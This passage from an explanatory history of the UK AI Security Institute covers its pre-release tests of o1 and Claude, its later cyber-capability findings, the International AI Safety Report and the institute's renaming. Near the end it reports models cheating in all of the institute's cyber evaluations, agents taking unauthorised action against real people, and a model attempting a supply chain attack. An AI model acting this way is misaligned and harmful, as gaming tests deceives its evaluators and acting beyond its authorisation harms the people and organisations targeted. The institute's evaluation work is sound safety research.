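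On the UK institute's cyber tasks, o1 solved 79% at novice level by Pass@10, and the upgraded Claude solved 90%, the same as in November. The published figures for apprentice level conflict. The summary at the start of the report's cyber chapter gives 46% for both models, but the detailed results later in the chapter give 36% for o1 and 46% for Claude. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the short version on NIST's website, matches the detailed results.

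The detailed results list 13 apprentice-level tasks, and six of 13 is 46%. No whole number of tasks gives 36%, since four is 31% and five is 38%. The institutes also reported 36% as o1's score on apprentice-level tasks that involved finding vulnerabilities, so someone may have copied that figure into the overall result by mistake. If so, 46% each is the better reading. The two figures differ by only one or two tasks.

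Claude solved 36% of 14 apprentice-level tasks in November and 46% of 13 a month later. The institutes described the full suite in the same terms both times, as 47 tasks. The model was supposedly the same too, but its ten-point gain was larger than its seven-point lead over its predecessor in November. The report does not explain the difference. The November test used a pre-release version, and the institute may have re-rated a task or changed its agent between the tests.

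In the US institute's 40 public cyber challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best reference model 35%. o1 solved every challenge that any other model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had. It was therefore ahead in the American cyber tests but slightly behind in most of the British ones, which shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. The institutes judged that, overall, o1 performed largely on a par with the reference models, apart from its extra ability in cryptography.

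### What the institutes held back and conceded

The UK institute tested both models' biological capabilities but published none of the results. It gave no specific reason in either report, but Ilott and Leung had written in November that some findings were too sensitive to release. The US institute published biology results from a public set of multiple-choice questions. The upgraded Claude was weaker than human experts in most categories, though it slightly outperformed them on DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools. These questions tested practical research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons, so readers learned little about one of the dangers the UK institute had been set up to measure.

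The November report described weaknesses in the data. In the software and reasoning tests, staff had not run some tasks the intended number of times. Some attempts were labelled "incomplete", which could mean that either the model or the equipment had failed. The institute believed it had fixed most of these problems but warned that the remaining ones might bias the results. It also had not read every attempt, so it may have marked some good solutions as failures because of small formatting errors.

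The institutes had little time for either exercise. They expected users to find ways of improving the models' performance that the testers had missed, and the UK institute wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's cyber capabilities. The institutes also spent much less on running the models than a person doing the same work would have cost, so a better-funded user might have got better results. Most of these limits would tend to make the scores too low.

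Both reports repeat the institute's usual caveat that its results do not show that a model is safe. According to its October post, the institute had only begun to define capability thresholds, meaning abilities that would signal a severe risk and should trigger protective measures. It aimed to decide in advance which test results would count as crossing each threshold. Without such criteria, a score of 36% on apprentice-level tasks could show whether a model was better than the last one, but not whether it was dangerous.

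In the same post, the institute asked companies for a version of each model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so that it could measure the model's full abilities, and for permission to train the model further. It also wanted regular technical discussions with the people who knew the model best, and access to the company's own test results. To gain time, it was considering doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but it did not yet know how similar the two would have to be.

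The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, by Ilott and Leung's count, including models that were already public. By the end of 2024 it had published full reports on two named models that it had tested before release. The report on Anthropic's Claude came out four weeks after the model's release, and the report on OpenAI's o1 about two weeks after. Both companies had received the findings in time to act on them, but neither US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* nor the summary of the o1 test mentions any resulting change.

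### What later tests found

The 2024 scores were soon out of date. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, combined its results from more than 30 systems. The best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and 50% of the time in 2025. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task. These percentages are average success rates over repeated attempts, so they cannot be compared directly with the Pass@10 scores in the joint reports, which are higher for the same ability.

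The trends report also partly filled the gap in biology. In late 2024, around the time of the joint tests, the institute first saw models write laboratory instructions that it judged feasible. In a separate study of people without a scientific background, the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for those who used a leading model as for those who had only the internet. The institute did not name the models, so these results do not show what it had found in Claude or o1.

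Progress in cyber then accelerated. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs, had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. Two models released that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above even the faster trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that they were beginning to exceed what the institute's tests could measure.

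By then the institute was also using cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack from the first break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company, in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 soon did so in two of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts and completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. These networks were easier targets than a well-protected company. The AI Security Institute noted in July 2026 that they had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

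The institute also continued joint testing with its US counterpart, now called CAISI. That same month, the two found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists this test along with some more troubling findings. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score may no longer mean that a model solved the tasks as intended. Later that year it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. In October it described how it had tightened the security of its test environment, and published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had attempted a software supply chain attack.

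## The international scientific report and the change of name

Besides testing models, the institute ran the secretariat for an international review of the science of AI risk. Governments at the Bletchley Park summit agreed to support the review, and Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. His team published the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI in May 2024 and the full version, renamed the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025.

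### Who wrote the report and who ran it

Three months after the summit, the UK government set out the project's principles and procedures in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). As chair, Bengio had the final say on the report's scope, writers, content and wording. He appointed a writing group to draft the text and senior advisers to guide it. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, nominated members of an Expert Advisory Panel, as did the European Union and the United Nations. The panel commented on drafts but could not veto them. If its members could not agree, Bengio decided, and anyone who still objected could have the objection printed in the report.

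The institute provided the secretariat, which recruited writers, worked with governments to form the panel, convened its meetings, gathered its comments and coordinated the resulting edits. The institute shared this work with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. For the final version, the secretariat had eight people from the institute and two from Mila.

The institute therefore had no formal say over the findings. It had some informal influence because its staff advised Bengio on whom to appoint and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. Bengio also sat on the institute's advisory board. In his forewords he wrote that the government had agreed to give the scientists "complete independence". The procedures support this claim, since they gave the final decision to him rather than a minister, but they also made much depend on his judgement.

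The procedures ruled out policy recommendations, and the report followed this rule almost entirely. The conclusion of the interim version came close to giving advice when it appealed to the precautionary principle. It argued that it was urgent to seek agreement on the risks and to spend more on studying and reducing them, though few governments would object to either.

### What the experts found

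Seventy-five experts contributed to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024), which they finished in about six months. It covered only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The experts reported that people were already using such systems for scams and deepfakes, that researchers could not explain in human terms how the models arrived at their outputs, and that no existing technique gave quantitative guarantees of safety. They disagreed about the pace of progress, with some thinking a slowdown by far the most likely outcome and others thinking extremely rapid progress possible or likely.

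The report includes two objections from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member of the panel. He found its general tone "excessively negative" and feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also wanted future versions to cover education, democratic processes and regulation, and called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission.

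The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025) had 96 contributors, and the OECD had joined the panel. By then the experts had more evidence in two fields the institute was testing. Researchers had built AI systems that could independently find and exploit some software vulnerabilities. In experiments on planning how to produce biological weapons, an AI system had sometimes done better than human experts with internet access. The experts added that a real attempt would still take substantial resources and skill, and that they could not fully assess the danger because much of the relevant research is secret. That secrecy supports DSIT's original case for a public tester with access to secret knowledge.

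The contributors disagreed most about loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They broadly agreed that the systems of the time could not cause this. Some experts considered it implausible that later systems would do so within several years, some considered it likely, and some thought the likelihood modest but the harm severe enough to deserve attention.

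The International AI Safety Report also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. A government that acts on thin evidence may choose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while one that waits for strong evidence may act too late. The institute's tests were one attempt to ease the dilemma by producing evidence sooner.

Bengio's team stopped work on the report on 5 December 2024. Before its publication on 29 January 2025, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had thought out of reach. In an added note, he asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

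### Criticism of the report, and its later history

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, called the interim version the most significant step so far toward a global understanding of the risks. But their paper, for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, also had several criticisms:

- The restriction to general-purpose AI left out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which were already having large effects on societies.
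- The writers covered only risks, although many countries cared as much or more about the benefits.
- Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and Britain had set the procedures unilaterally.
- The writers relied on published sources and had no way to take in classified or proprietary data.

Pouget and her or his co-authors regarded these limits as inevitable compromises in a new and urgent project.

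They compared the project with the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, whose summaries need line-by-line approval from 195 governments. This brings political support, but the process typically takes five to seven years. The British arrangement had a clear advantage for a subject on which a text can become outdated in eight weeks.

The UK government (2025) responded to the charge that Britain had set the procedures alone by writing that Bengio and the panel had agreed them. Both accounts could be true if British officials drafted the procedures and Bengio and the panel then accepted them.

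Bengio dealt with some of the other complaints in the final version. He had kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, and afterwards he invited evidence from them and from civil society. Fourteen companies reviewed the final version, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's Zhipu, but not OpenAI. He had also promised more on the environment, and that section grew from about two pages to eleven. The report still covered only general-purpose AI and still focused on risks.

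The government promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home for it. More than 100 experts produced a second edition of the report in February 2026. The secretariat was still at the institute then, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) again lists staff from Mila beside the British team. The UN now has its own scientific panel, co-chaired by Bengio and Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report, released in July 2026, also covers the opportunities AI offers, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

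### Seoul and the network of institutes

Bengio's team presented the interim version at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where sixteen AI companies made voluntary commitments with no legal force. The companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris, and to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. They also pledged to disclose government testing, and British lawmakers later accused Google of breaking that pledge.

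Governments also agreed in Seoul to link their AI safety institutes in an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted similar organisations in ten other countries by November 2026, including France and Japan, and wrote that Britain had often helped to set them up. Pouget and colleagues had thought the network would be a logical successor to run the scientific report, but worried that its institutional future was uncertain.

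### Labour's promised law

Labour came to power in July 2024 with a manifesto promise of binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI. It included the plan in that month's King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government intends to pass. In November, Kyle said the legislation would also make the institute an arm's-length body, separate from the ministry. In early 2025, in a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website, the government was still promising "highly targeted legislation" that would build on the Seoul commitments and strengthen the institute's role.

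Such a law would have turned some of the companies' promises into duties. It could also have protected the institute from sudden changes by ministers, who can rename or move a team inside a ministry without a vote in Parliament. Kyle renamed the institute in a speech, and in July 2026 Andy Burnham's government moved responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (UK government, *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*). MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported the move on the day the government announced the end of DSIT.

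It is unclear whether the law would have let the institute stop a dangerous release. Strengthening its role could have meant many things, and Kyle said in February 2025 that its testing was "not a barrier to market access".

No such law had followed by early December 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models or halt their deployment and the lack of mandatory incident reporting. It also suggested a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

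Twelve days later, Burnham called for an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The bill he promised to pass concerned the cyber security of essential services, not the development of frontier models.

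### The new name

Kyle announced the name change on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gives the details.

The main addition was a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on crimes such as fraud and making child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. A few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He said the results would go to allies, not the public, although the institute has since published some such findings, including those on Kimi K3.

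The government also announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The 2023 mandate had covered bias under societal impacts, and the institute had done some work on it, such as its career-advice experiment. Freedom of speech was not one of the mandate's four areas, so excluding it changed little.

Kyle told the committee chair that DSIT was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of solutions to discrimination. These programmes may be useful, but they do not replace bias testing by a team that can sometimes examine frontier models before release.

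The institute continued its work on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, though the written announcement does not mention loss of control. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". In both the speech and the letter, he cited Bengio's report, which the institute's staff had helped to produce, as a reason to take risks from the models themselves seriously.

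### Retreat or relabelling

Some observers took the new name as a sign that Britain was giving up on AI safety. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign an international agreement on AI. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* linked the renaming to a wider controversy over signs that the government was reducing its focus on safety. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from the renamed institute's scope.

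Kyle's language gave these critics some support. In Munich he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and presented security as a condition for growth. The government also used the announcement to publicise a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services and science. A separate team, the Sovereign AI unit, handled the partnership, but ministers now wanted Anthropic's help with growth as well as its permission to test its models, which gave them another reason to avoid a quarrel with the company.

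The government replied that the work would not change. Hogarth said the institute's focus had been on security "from the start", and Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the team's longstanding priorities. This claim of continuity is largely right about misuse, which Hogarth had narrowed to cyber, chemical and biological risks a year earlier. It is less convincing about the institute as a whole, because societal impacts had been one of its four areas, with their own research director. The government called the change a "reset" in the same announcement, which is hard to reconcile with Kyle's assurance.

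The institute's later work mostly supports the view that it did not abandon safety. It continued to test models before release and to study agents that act without permission. The AI Security Institute also lists more than £15 million in grants among its work on solutions to AI risks. It kept some work on social questions too, and its trends report of December 2025 covered persuasion and people's use of AI for emotional support. The critics have the better case on bias, because the government openly excluded it and gave the work to programmes of a different kind.

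Loss of control became more prominent in the institute's advice to ministers. At the prime minister's request, the institute published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on 30 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute's directors told him current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems. After talking to the institute and to the heads of AI companies, Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement.
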